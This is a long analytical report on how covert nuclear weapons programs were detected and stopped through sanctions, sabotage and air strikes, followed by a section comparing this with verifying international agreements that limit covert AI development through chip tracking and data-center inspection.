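These are good reasons to doubt that many countries have secret arsenals. They apply less well to programs that failed or stopped early, because a government gains little by admitting to one. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs when de Klerk disclosed them, and if he had not, outsiders might still be arguing about what its uranium was for.

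Recent programs are also more likely than old ones to be missing from the record. A program that began in 2015 and took the median 18 years to prove would not enter it until 2033. Any recent program we already know about was found quickly, so comparing old and new cases would make detection seem to have improved even if it had not.

Deterrence has the opposite effect. If a government decides not to build a secret plant because inspectors would probably find it, the system has succeeded, but there is no case to count. The governments that went ahead may have been unusually good at hiding or unusually reckless, and we cannot tell which from the record. It is therefore risky to assume that an average government would succeed as often as they did.

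The known cases are also few. Even if Narang's ten hiders were a random sample, one success in ten would be consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The cases were not independent either. Khan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, so informants in one network could help expose several programs. A state that avoided such a network would have had fewer outsiders who could betray it, but would have had to develop more of the technology itself.

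Finally, inspection changed after 1991. Nearly all the programs in the table began before environmental sampling, commercial satellite images and the Additional Protocol were in regular use. This is a reason to expect shorter lags today, but there has been little chance to test that expectation. Only one of the seven programs, Syria's reactor, began after 1997. The IAEA missed it, but Syria had no Additional Protocol in force.

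Baker found no known case of a state building or operating a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol, and considers the protocol nearly untested against such attempts. States with something to hide can decline to join, which would produce a good record even if the protocol added little. The main exception is Iran, where the protocol helped inspectors expose past work, mostly at sites Iran had already cleared. Narang told MIT News that "hiders are getting smarter," and governments can learn from earlier failures.

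### Misses and false alarms

Most evidence of secret nuclear work is ambiguous, as Iraq's aluminum tubes were, so an intelligence agency has to decide how much evidence it needs before accusing a country. If it requires less, it will miss fewer cheats but wrongly accuse more countries.

The number of innocent countries makes this worse. Suppose that five countries out of 100 have secret programs. A cautious agency catches three of the five and wrongly accuses 2 percent of the other 95, or about two countries. After an embarrassing miss, it starts acting on weaker evidence. It now catches four of the five but wrongly accuses 10 percent of the other 95, which is nine or ten countries. It has caught one more program but made about eight more false accusations, and most of its accusations are now wrong. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever cheating is rare and the evidence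 is weak.

Analysts have often thought this tradeoff worthwhile. According to a CIA history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, analysts tended to lean toward the most plausible worst case. They believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to buy more protection than it needed. That reasoning made some sense when the usual response to an overestimate was a larger defense budget, but it is much harder to defend when the response may be an invasion, as it was in Iraq.

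An agency can reduce both errors with better evidence. Access to Iraqi sites and records in early 2003 let inspectors reject the claim about the tubes without becoming less alert to real enrichment work. But a state with a real program has the strongest reason to refuse access. Innocent states sometimes refuse too, to protect military secrets or their pride, so a refusal justifies more suspicion but does not prove that the state has a program.

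## Once a program was found, did pressure or force stop it?

A government that discovers a covert program can apply pressure, sabotage the program in secret, or attack it openly. Pressure mainly means imposing sanctions or threatening to withdraw aid and military protection. It has worked best on governments that depended on the country applying it. Air strikes have destroyed reactors and enrichment plants, but what happened afterward has varied a great deal.

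### Do sanctions work?

Nicholas Miller, the political scientist who studied US predictions about nuclear programs, also studied US sanctions over them, using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) concludes that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt programs already under way but have deterred other governments from starting one. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, found that sanctions stopped an existing program in only three of 22 cases (about 14 percent), according to *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a collection of reviews of the book.

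Miller thinks this poor record hides a larger success. To use invented numbers, suppose that 20 governments want a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. Those 15 expect ruinous sanctions, so they never start a program. The other five have little to lose, so they start one and carry on under sanctions. Anyone who looked only at the sanctions imposed would count five failures out of five and miss the 15 governments that the threat had deterred.

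The threat of sanctions works only if governments believe it. Miller argues that they had reason to from the 1970s, when Congress passed laws that penalized countries for seeking nuclear weapons. The target must also rely on the United States for trade, aid or troops. Miller (2014) found in a doctoral thesis that sanctions can still stop an existing program if the government underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, started their programs before Congress passed the laws.

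A country with nuclear power stations is even more exposed to detection and pressure. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian program attracts monitoring and gives other governments more that they can cut off.

The reviewers in the roundtable mostly accept Miller's argument, but they note that the effect of US threats is hard to isolate. Julia Macdonald notes that exporting governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the same time, which made equipment harder to buy. Matthew Fuhrmann asks how much of the effect is due to the NPT, though he adds that Miller found a similar pattern after controlling for treaty membership. Andrew Coe doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. He thinks rewards failed with Pakistan because it expected to receive them whether or not it stopped.

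The argument for deterrence is plausible, and Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan as countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programs. But a government that has just discovered a covert program can take little reassurance from this, because the threat did not deter whoever is running that program.

### The insider who exposed Taiwan's program

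Taiwan is the best example of pressure ending a program that had already begun. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, and two years later Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, launched a secret project to prepare for building one. The project used a Canadian research reactor and an officially civilian nuclear institute. Its aim was to be able to build bombs quickly without keeping a stockpile that the United States might discover.

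*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified documents, reports that US officials learned in October 1973 that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about buying a reprocessing plant. US officials confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, and each time its government promised to stop. The United States also sent its own inspection teams. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate."

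Taiwan's promises did not end its nuclear weapons program. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of a book by Albright and Stricker, describes a secret 1977 agreement that interrupted the work but left Taiwan room to continue. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered Taiwan's nuclear research institute to become capable of producing weapons within three to six months, about as long as the army thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. Taiwan was also building a secret plant to separate plutonium.

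By then the CIA had an informant inside the program. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, began working for the agency in 1984. For four years he met a CIA officer every few months in safehouses around Taipei, answered questions and photographed documents. He told CNN that he feared a Taiwanese bomb would provoke a war with China (Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*).

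In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the program. Albright told CNN that Chang had given Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that by March Taiwan had stopped building the plutonium plant and shut down the reactor. Fifty trucks filled the plant with concrete. Taiwan completed the main steps in less than a year, although removing most of the reactor's used fuel took longer.

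Taiwan gave in even though China still threatened it. The United States supplied Taiwan's weapons and power reactor fuel, and no other country was likely to protect it. The Institute for Science and International Security concludes that powerful allies have more leverage than they may think, but concedes that few countries face such extreme pressure. Even with this leverage, the United States took 12 years after first confronting Taiwan's leaders to shut the program down, and it needed help from someone inside it.

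### Countries with little to lose

Pakistan also depended on the United States, but US sanctions in 1977 and 1978 did not stop its program. In the 1980s Washington kept providing aid because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

North Korea traded very little with the United States, so American sanctions had little trade to cut off. China, its main trading partner, did not want the government to collapse. The UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's major exports in 2016 and 2017, but Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *From Crisis to Opportunity*, note that the country was still making highly enriched uranium after nearly three decades of US sanctions. They find that earlier policies that included economic and political incentives, such as the Agreed Framework, had some limited success. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

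A major power's protection also weakens the official response. Roberts warned in 2012 that governments had no agreed way to deal with countries that broke their commitments, and that Iran could leave the NPT without penalty.

A second problem is that sanctions give a government no reason to comply if it expects them to continue anyway. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries that limited their programs. Iraq remained under sanctions after it disarmed. Libya gave up its program, and eight years later NATO helped overthrow its leader. Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal when President Trump withdrew and restored sanctions.

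North Korea fits this argument much less well than Iran does. The United States was slow to deliver what it had promised in 1994, but North Korea may have begun its enrichment program before the worst of the delays. Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 percent when the United States left the deal, and had more than 400 kg of it seven years later, despite severe sanctions throughout.

### Stuxnet and other sabotage

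Sabotage can slow a program without an open attack, and the country responsible can usually deny it. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and was discovered in 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created it, though neither has officially said so.

Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the time of the Stuxnet attack, roughly a tenth of those installed at the targeted plant. Outsiders know this because IAEA inspectors were visiting regularly and counting the machines. Some American officials put the total delay to Iran's nuclear program, including the effect of sanctions, at up to two years. Independent analysts thought Stuxnet itself achieved much less, because Iran replaced the machines and its output of low-enriched uranium kept rising in 2010.

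Other operations provoked a stronger reaction. In November 2020 attackers used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, and its parliament quickly passed a law requiring more enrichment and less inspection. Under that law, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. Iran also wanted to put pressure on the United States in talks at the time, so it might have taken these steps eventually. But the attacks gave Iranian hardliners an occasion to demand them, and outsiders' later loss of knowledge about the program lasted longer than the damage to the plant.

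### Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq down?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. People still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

Those who credit Israel's 1981 strike point out that Iraq could have used the reactor to make plutonium. Iraq never rebuilt it, and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. After the 1991 Gulf War, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave a satellite photograph of the ruins to the general who had commanded Israel's air force at the time of the strike. Cheney had written on it that the raid made the American war effort much easier.

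Skeptics reply that Osirak would have been a poor place to make a bomb in secret, because French technicians were going to work there and the IAEA was going to inspect it. In a 2011 article, Braut-Hegghammer argued from Iraqi sources that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route to a bomb. Iraq freed a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on enrichment. The program's staff grew from hundreds to thousands, and inspectors did not discover the work for ten years.

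Whether Israel's June 1981 strike caused Iraq's program depends on what Iraq had already decided by then. The WMD Commission dates the formal start of the enrichment effort to soon after the war with Iran began in September 1980, which may have been before the strike. If so, the strike did not cause the program, though it may have made it larger. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the earlier work lacked a firm order from Iraq's leadership. On either account, Iraq put far more money and people into the program after the strike, and put them where inspectors could not see them.

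The raid therefore probably delayed the earliest date Iraq could have had a plutonium bomb, but made it more likely that Iraq would eventually build some kind of bomb. By 1991, Iraq was close enough to a bomb that ending the program took a war and years of inspections.

### The reactor in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. The IAEA had not known it existed. Israeli intelligence had obtained photographs from inside the building and shown them to the United States that spring. American agencies were confident that it was a reactor, built with North Korean help. They had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, partly because they had found no reprocessing plant. Four years after the false alarm over Iraq, President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it on that evidence.

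Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Bashar al-Assad to avoid retaliating, and he did not retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up another building on the site.

The United States gave the IAEA its evidence only in April 2008, seven months after the raid. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, objected that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could establish what it was. Inspectors visited once, that June, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused them further access. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

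The investigation made progress again in 2024, when inspectors took samples at three other places they suspected were connected to the reactor. In September 2025 the IAEA reported it had found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. Syria's new government said it had no information that could explain the particles, though it had let inspectors return. Eighteen years after the bombing, the agency was still trying to establish what Syria had been doing.

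As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to build another reactor, so this is the strongest case for force. Islamic State later controlled the area around the site, so the reactor's absence looks even more fortunate. But Syria had only one known reactor, relied on foreigners to build it and was in a civil war by 2011. A country with several plants and its own engineers would have found it much easier to start again.

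### Iran since June 2025

Iran was such a country. It also had highly enriched uranium that it could move by truck, so destroying its plants would not necessarily destroy the uranium.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. In a leaked early assessment, US military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

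The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. But Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to its enriched uranium.

Inspectors stayed in Iran throughout the war but left on 4 July, after Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA told its Board that by November 2025 they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but Iran still kept them out of the bombed ones. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile restored UN sanctions on Iran, and Iran responded by ending a new agreement on how inspections would resume.

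On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials. The Associated Press lists command centers, air defenses, missile sites and airfields among the targets. Nuclear facilities were also hit during the war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 2 March the IAEA (2026) said it had so far seen no rise in radiation. The danger spread to the United Arab Emirates in May, when a drone strike damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station and forced it to use diesel generators (IAEA, 2026).

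### What the IAEA could no longer verify

When the IAEA circulated its next report on Iran on 13 November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, it had still not seen any of the bombed sites. Its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia.

The last figure the agency had for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was 440.9 kg, its estimate for the day the bombing began. The amount of uranium-235 in that stock shows why the figure matters:

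440.9 kg × 0.60 = about 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg per significant quantity = about 10.6

So the stock held enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, if Iran enriched it further. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60 percent. Even if inspectors recovered nine-tenths of the stock, the missing tenth would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity.

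IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify such material every month. The agency told its members that, without access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes. Inspectors have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the strikes targeted, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. If the plant survived, Iran may have a large stock of highly enriched uranium and somewhere to enrich it further.

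Iran blames the attackers for all this. Its ambassador to the IAEA made that argument after the first war (Najafi, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, 2025). He repeated it in November 2026, saying that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has also called it "irrational" to expect routine inspections while it is under attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). It told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening more strikes on its nuclear sites, but promised to resume its obligations once conditions allowed.

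The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's argument is reasonable for visits during the fighting but weaker for the many months without fighting, when Iran could at least have told the agency what remained of its uranium. Iranian officials may fear that anything they tell inspectors about the uranium's location will help someone bomb it, and they complained to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on the nuclear program. Safeguards depend on a government declaring where its nuclear material is, and Iran now has a military reason not to do so.

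### How much time did each method buy?

Estimates of the time gained depend on what each government would otherwise have done, which nobody can know. For comparison, the table includes the two negotiated agreements discussed earlier.

| Method and case | Time bought | Main cost | Effect on outsiders' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on Taiwan, 1976–1988 | No known program in the 38 years since | Twelve years of confrontations and broken promises | Improved, with US inspectors on site |
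| Freeze in North Korea, 1994–2002 | About eight years for plutonium | Fuel oil and other concessions | Good at the frozen plants, poor elsewhere |
| Nuclear deal with Iran, 2016–2019 | Just over three years within the limits | Relief from sanctions | The best access inspectors have had there |
| Stuxnet in Iran, about 2009–2010 | Disputed, at most about two years | Risk of retaliation | Little change |
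| Strike on Osirak, 1981 | Disputed | A larger secret program | Much worse |
| Strike on Syria's reactor, 2007 | No known reactor in the 19 years since | Risk of war, and lost evidence | The site became known, but Syria cleared it |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Unknown, with early estimates from months to two years | Two wars | Much worse |

The longest delays came in Taiwan and Syria, for different reasons. Taiwan depended too heavily on its protector to risk losing it, while Syria could not easily replace the reactor it had lost. Neither condition held in North Korea, where a strike could also have set off a devastating war. Iran lost its plants but still had its engineers and perhaps its uranium.

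Iraq's defeat in 1991 opened the country to inspectors, so force does not always reduce what outsiders know. But the air attacks on Osirak, Syria and Iran left each government in control of the site that was attacked.

### Did attacking Iran make a bomb less likely?

Supporters of the strikes can point to how fast Iran was producing highly enriched uranium. Between February and May 2025, its stock of 60 percent uranium grew from about 275 kg to 409 kg, according to IAEA figures. The added 134 kg contained about 80 kg of uranium-235, so Iran was adding roughly one significant quantity a month. Seven years of renewed US sanctions had not stopped production, and inspectors could only report the growing total. If the strikes have kept the enrichment plants idle since, they may have prevented Iran from making material for a dozen or more additional bombs.

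Opponents of the strikes answer that Iran already had enough enriched uranium for about ten bombs, and that the strikes left nobody outside Iran sure where it was. They also argue that an earlier agreement had kept Iran's enrichment at low levels without bombing, and that American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days after Israel attacked. Nobody knows whether those talks would have succeeded, since the two sides still disagreed about whether Iran could enrich uranium at all.

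The effect on Iran's motives is harder to judge. Its leaders have now seen two attacks in less than nine months, while North Korea has tested bombs and avoided attack. The second attack also killed Khamenei, whose religious ruling against nuclear weapons Iranian officials had long cited as proof that they did not want them. His successors have a stronger reason to build a bomb, and one possible restraint is gone, but they may still decide against it. Iraq expanded its program after Israel bombed Osirak, while Syria, as far as anyone knows, did not restart its program after its reactor was bombed.

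Whether the strikes succeeded depends mostly on where the uranium is. If it lies under rubble that satellites can watch, Iran would have to dig it out in view of its enemies before using it, and the attacks may have delayed a bomb by several years. If Iran moved it before the bombing and kept a working enrichment plant, the program is smaller than it was in June 2025 but could be closer to a bomb than anyone outside can tell. In November 2026 the IAEA lacked the information to rule out either possibility.

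## Would a covert AI project be easier or harder to find?

A covert AI project is AI development hidden in breach of an agreement or law that limits it. Nobody has yet had to search for one, because no international limit of this kind exists, but several groups of researchers have worked out what the search would involve. A project with hundreds of thousands of chips would give searchers more to look for than most secret bomb programs did, while one with a few thousand would give them less. Much of the disagreement is about how small a dangerous project could be.

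### Chips compared with uranium

Developers train an advanced AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips, often for months. They need chips, data and algorithms (the methods that turn the data into a working model). Inspectors can count chips, while data and algorithms are only information, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement track the chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. Researchers measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

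| Feature | Secret bomb program | Covert AI project | Which is easier to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state can make itself | Advanced chips, which very few companies can make | AI project, if it needs new chips |
| Amount that matters | Fixed, at 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | No agreed amount, and it falls as algorithms improve | Bomb program |
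| Power and cooling | Low for centrifuges | High for a large project, ordinary for a small one | AI project, if large |
| Traces left behind | Particles that last for decades | Records that the owner can erase | Bomb program |
| Specialists | Hundreds to thousands | Perhaps hundreds, and fewer as AI does more of the work | About the same for now |
| Permitted and forbidden work | Instruments can measure the enrichment level | Often the same chips, buildings and staff | Bomb program |

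The searchers' biggest advantage is that the supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement to halt work toward superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. MIRI points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Khan could order centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory that normally served the car and oil industries, but a factory like that could not make an advanced AI chip. China is weakening this advantage by building its own chip industry, and controls on new chips do nothing about the millions that already exist.

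A large project would also use a lot of electricity, far more than centrifuges do. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimates in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 0.27 kilowatts each, assuming efficient future chips. An actual H100, with its cooling and its share of a server, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would need about 700 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces, while 10,000 would need about 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data center.

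Once it has ended, a covert AI project would be harder to find than a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin 16 years after Iran had cleared the site. But once the owner has erased the files, a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that did ordinary work. Anyone who has the finished model can also copy it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Inspectors who seize enriched uranium can weigh it and work out roughly what is missing, but if they seize a model, they can't tell how many copies remain elsewhere. The IAEA had the same problem with the Khan network's computer files. This makes it much more important to find an AI project before training ends.

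The top AI companies employ about as many specialists as past weapons programs did. MIRI estimates that they have about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom are critical to progress. Iraq's nuclear program employed thousands. A government could watch a few hundred well-known researchers, and some of them might report a secret project, as Chang did in Taiwan.

It is harder to tell permitted work from forbidden work in AI than in nuclear programs. An instrument can show whether uranium is 4 percent or 90 percent uranium-235, but a data center training a forbidden model may look exactly like one answering customers' questions. The closest historical match is Biopreparat, the Soviet organization that made both vaccines and biological weapons.

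### Checking declared data centers

Baker, whose 2023 study compared AI agreements with nuclear ones, later helped to write a much more detailed plan. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from a framework that the IAEA uses. Organizations with large numbers of AI chips would declare the chips and what they did with them. Inspectors would then have four tasks:

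- confirm that the declared work happened as described
- test whether that work obeyed the rules
- check that nobody used the declared chips for anything else
- check that nobody had a large undeclared stock of chips

The first three tasks concern declared data centers, and the fourth is the search for undeclared facilities. A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared data centers but find only 30 percent of undeclared data centers. A sensible cheater would build an undeclared one, so the chance of detection would be about 30 percent, however good the other checks were.

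The main proposal for verifying declared sites is a form of bookkeeping. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a register in which a data center records everything its chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether it produced the declared result. They would then check whether the unaccounted chip time was enough for a violation. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the time on 10,000 chips, the remainder would equal 500 chips running continuously. As with the IAEA's material balance, the same percentage error matters more at a larger site.

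Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to collect the evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, depend on people. Governments could start using those three fairly soon, but the results would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal they were. The technical methods could reveal more, but a capable government could probably get around them until engineers have done much more work. All six are meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they could miss a smaller project.

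*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford University, similarly concluded that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. The researchers made some pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms would improve quickly and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work. They proposed installing new monitoring equipment in data centers and setting up a data center that both sides have checked. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the United States arrange to build a fully verifiable data center. The IAEA had decades to refine its seals, cameras and measurements, but most of the equivalent tools for AI are still designs.

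### Finding undeclared data centers

The IAEA was weakest at finding undeclared facilities, and all the proposals treat this as a serious problem for AI too. Satellites can find a very large data center and give a rough idea of its size. They can't show what its chips are computing, and they are much less useful for finding a small data center inside an ordinary building.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors would count existing chips, install cameras to check that none were removed, and follow new ones from the factory to a declared data center. Governments could start this with today's technology if they were willing to admit inspectors. Later, inspectors might estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responded to signals from computers around the world, but someone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could fake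 the responses.

Inspectors can count AI chips one by one, unlike the powders and liquids in a reprocessing plant, but it is hard to know how many chips there should be. Companies sold millions before anyone planned to track them, and brokers resold some. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that estimates of China's computing power vary widely. No government has records of its AI chips as complete as those South Africa kept for its enrichment plant.

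Researchers disagree about whether a cheater could spread a project over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will soon work almost as well as using a single data center, so inspectors would have to cover small data centers too. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that the largest successful attempt at this so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, even with proper AI chips. It also cites an estimate that training one such model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organize in secret.

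That is a good reason not to worry much about phones and home computers, but it is less reassuring about a government that owns ten buildings with several thousand AI chips each. Companies that could build one large data center have had little reason to split training across sites, so their record may understate what a determined cheater could do.

### How much computing power could stay hidden?

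The published estimates are partly guesswork. A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the institute's draft agreement, but adds that "nobody knows". The researcher assumes that inspectors find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The missing chips would be ones hidden before the agreement began, or gaming chips bought in bulk and adapted. MIRI expects the number to fall over time as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

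Even the low figure is a lot of computing power. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. By outside estimates, OpenAI needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. On 10,000 hidden chips, the same training would take:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

GPT-4 is long out of date, but algorithms have improved since 2023, so the same chips could now train a considerably better model.

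A second estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In a supplement on covert projects, it estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and runs the operation competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently but never gets unambiguous evidence of the violation.

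The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, which would make the range 200,000 to 2.8 million. The top of that range is more than five times MIRI's highest figure, partly because the scenario assumes a very large world stock. A count would also have to be very accurate, since a 1 percent error in a stock of 200 million is 2 million H100-equivalents, more than enough to conceal any amount in MIRI's range.

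Chip smuggling gives some evidence to compare with these guesses. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Court cases and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so if the median is right, more than half left no public evidence.

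This is a reason to doubt that only 10,000 chips would escape. But the smugglers were evading one country's export rules, and no inspectors were counting chips inside China. An agreement with China's consent would give outsiders much better access. Every potential cheater would also have advance notice to hide chips before the first count, which is why the period before an agreement begins matters so much in both estimates. The upper half of MIRI's range seems more realistic than the lower half, at least for the first few years.

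### Could anyone verify limits on research?

If algorithms keep improving, a hidden stock of chips becomes more useful every year. Some proposals would therefore restrict both chips and research on more capable AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check such a rule and finds that much of the research needs very little equipment.

Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, which examined the new methods behind two AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that small. According to MIRI, its proposed chip controls would block only about a third of such innovations even if they succeeded completely.

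A covert project would be harder to hide if researchers have to test their ideas on a large scale. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances help only when developers use a great deal of computing power. A covert team might have a promising idea but lack the chips to test it. Under MIRI's draft, anyone who used monitored chips for a training run of more than 10²² operations would have to show the code to inspectors, who would check it for unapproved methods. This would stop a covert team from using a declared data center for its large experiments, but a team with its own hidden chips could still run them, since 10,000 H100s could do that much computing in about 42 minutes.

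Critics of *AI 2040* raised a more basic objection, that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Counting chips and limiting large data centers would then achieve little, just as guarding uranium mines would if bombs could be made without uranium. Others think such a discovery is unlikely because so much past progress has depended on scale.

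Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research limits. For known companies, the most promising are automated reviews of their code and of what their AI systems are working on. Inspectors could also have permanent offices at these companies, as regulators have had at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Another method is to test new models for abilities that the permitted research can't explain. This is a little like the IAEA's discovery that North Korea's plutonium did not match its waste, except that inspectors would need access to the model, which a covert team would not provide.

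Scher prioritizes whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding unknown projects. An agreement could offer informants money and promise asylum to them and their families. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A legal ban would also discourage most people from joining a covert project. Scher informally estimates that worldwide effort on the most advanced research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The estimate is speculative and may apply poorly to a secret government program, whose staff would be following orders and might believe that a rival country was cheating too.

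### Why would a country refuse to prove its innocence?

A government that is obeying an agreement may still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this helps explain why arms control is so rare. Inspectors need enough access to be sure that a country is complying, but the same access can expose military secrets that a rival could use in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one.

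Harack and colleagues give the example of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him, and that foreign governments would use this against him. The problem is smaller when inspections reveal little besides whether a country is complying, or when spies and satellites have already revealed what else inspectors would learn.

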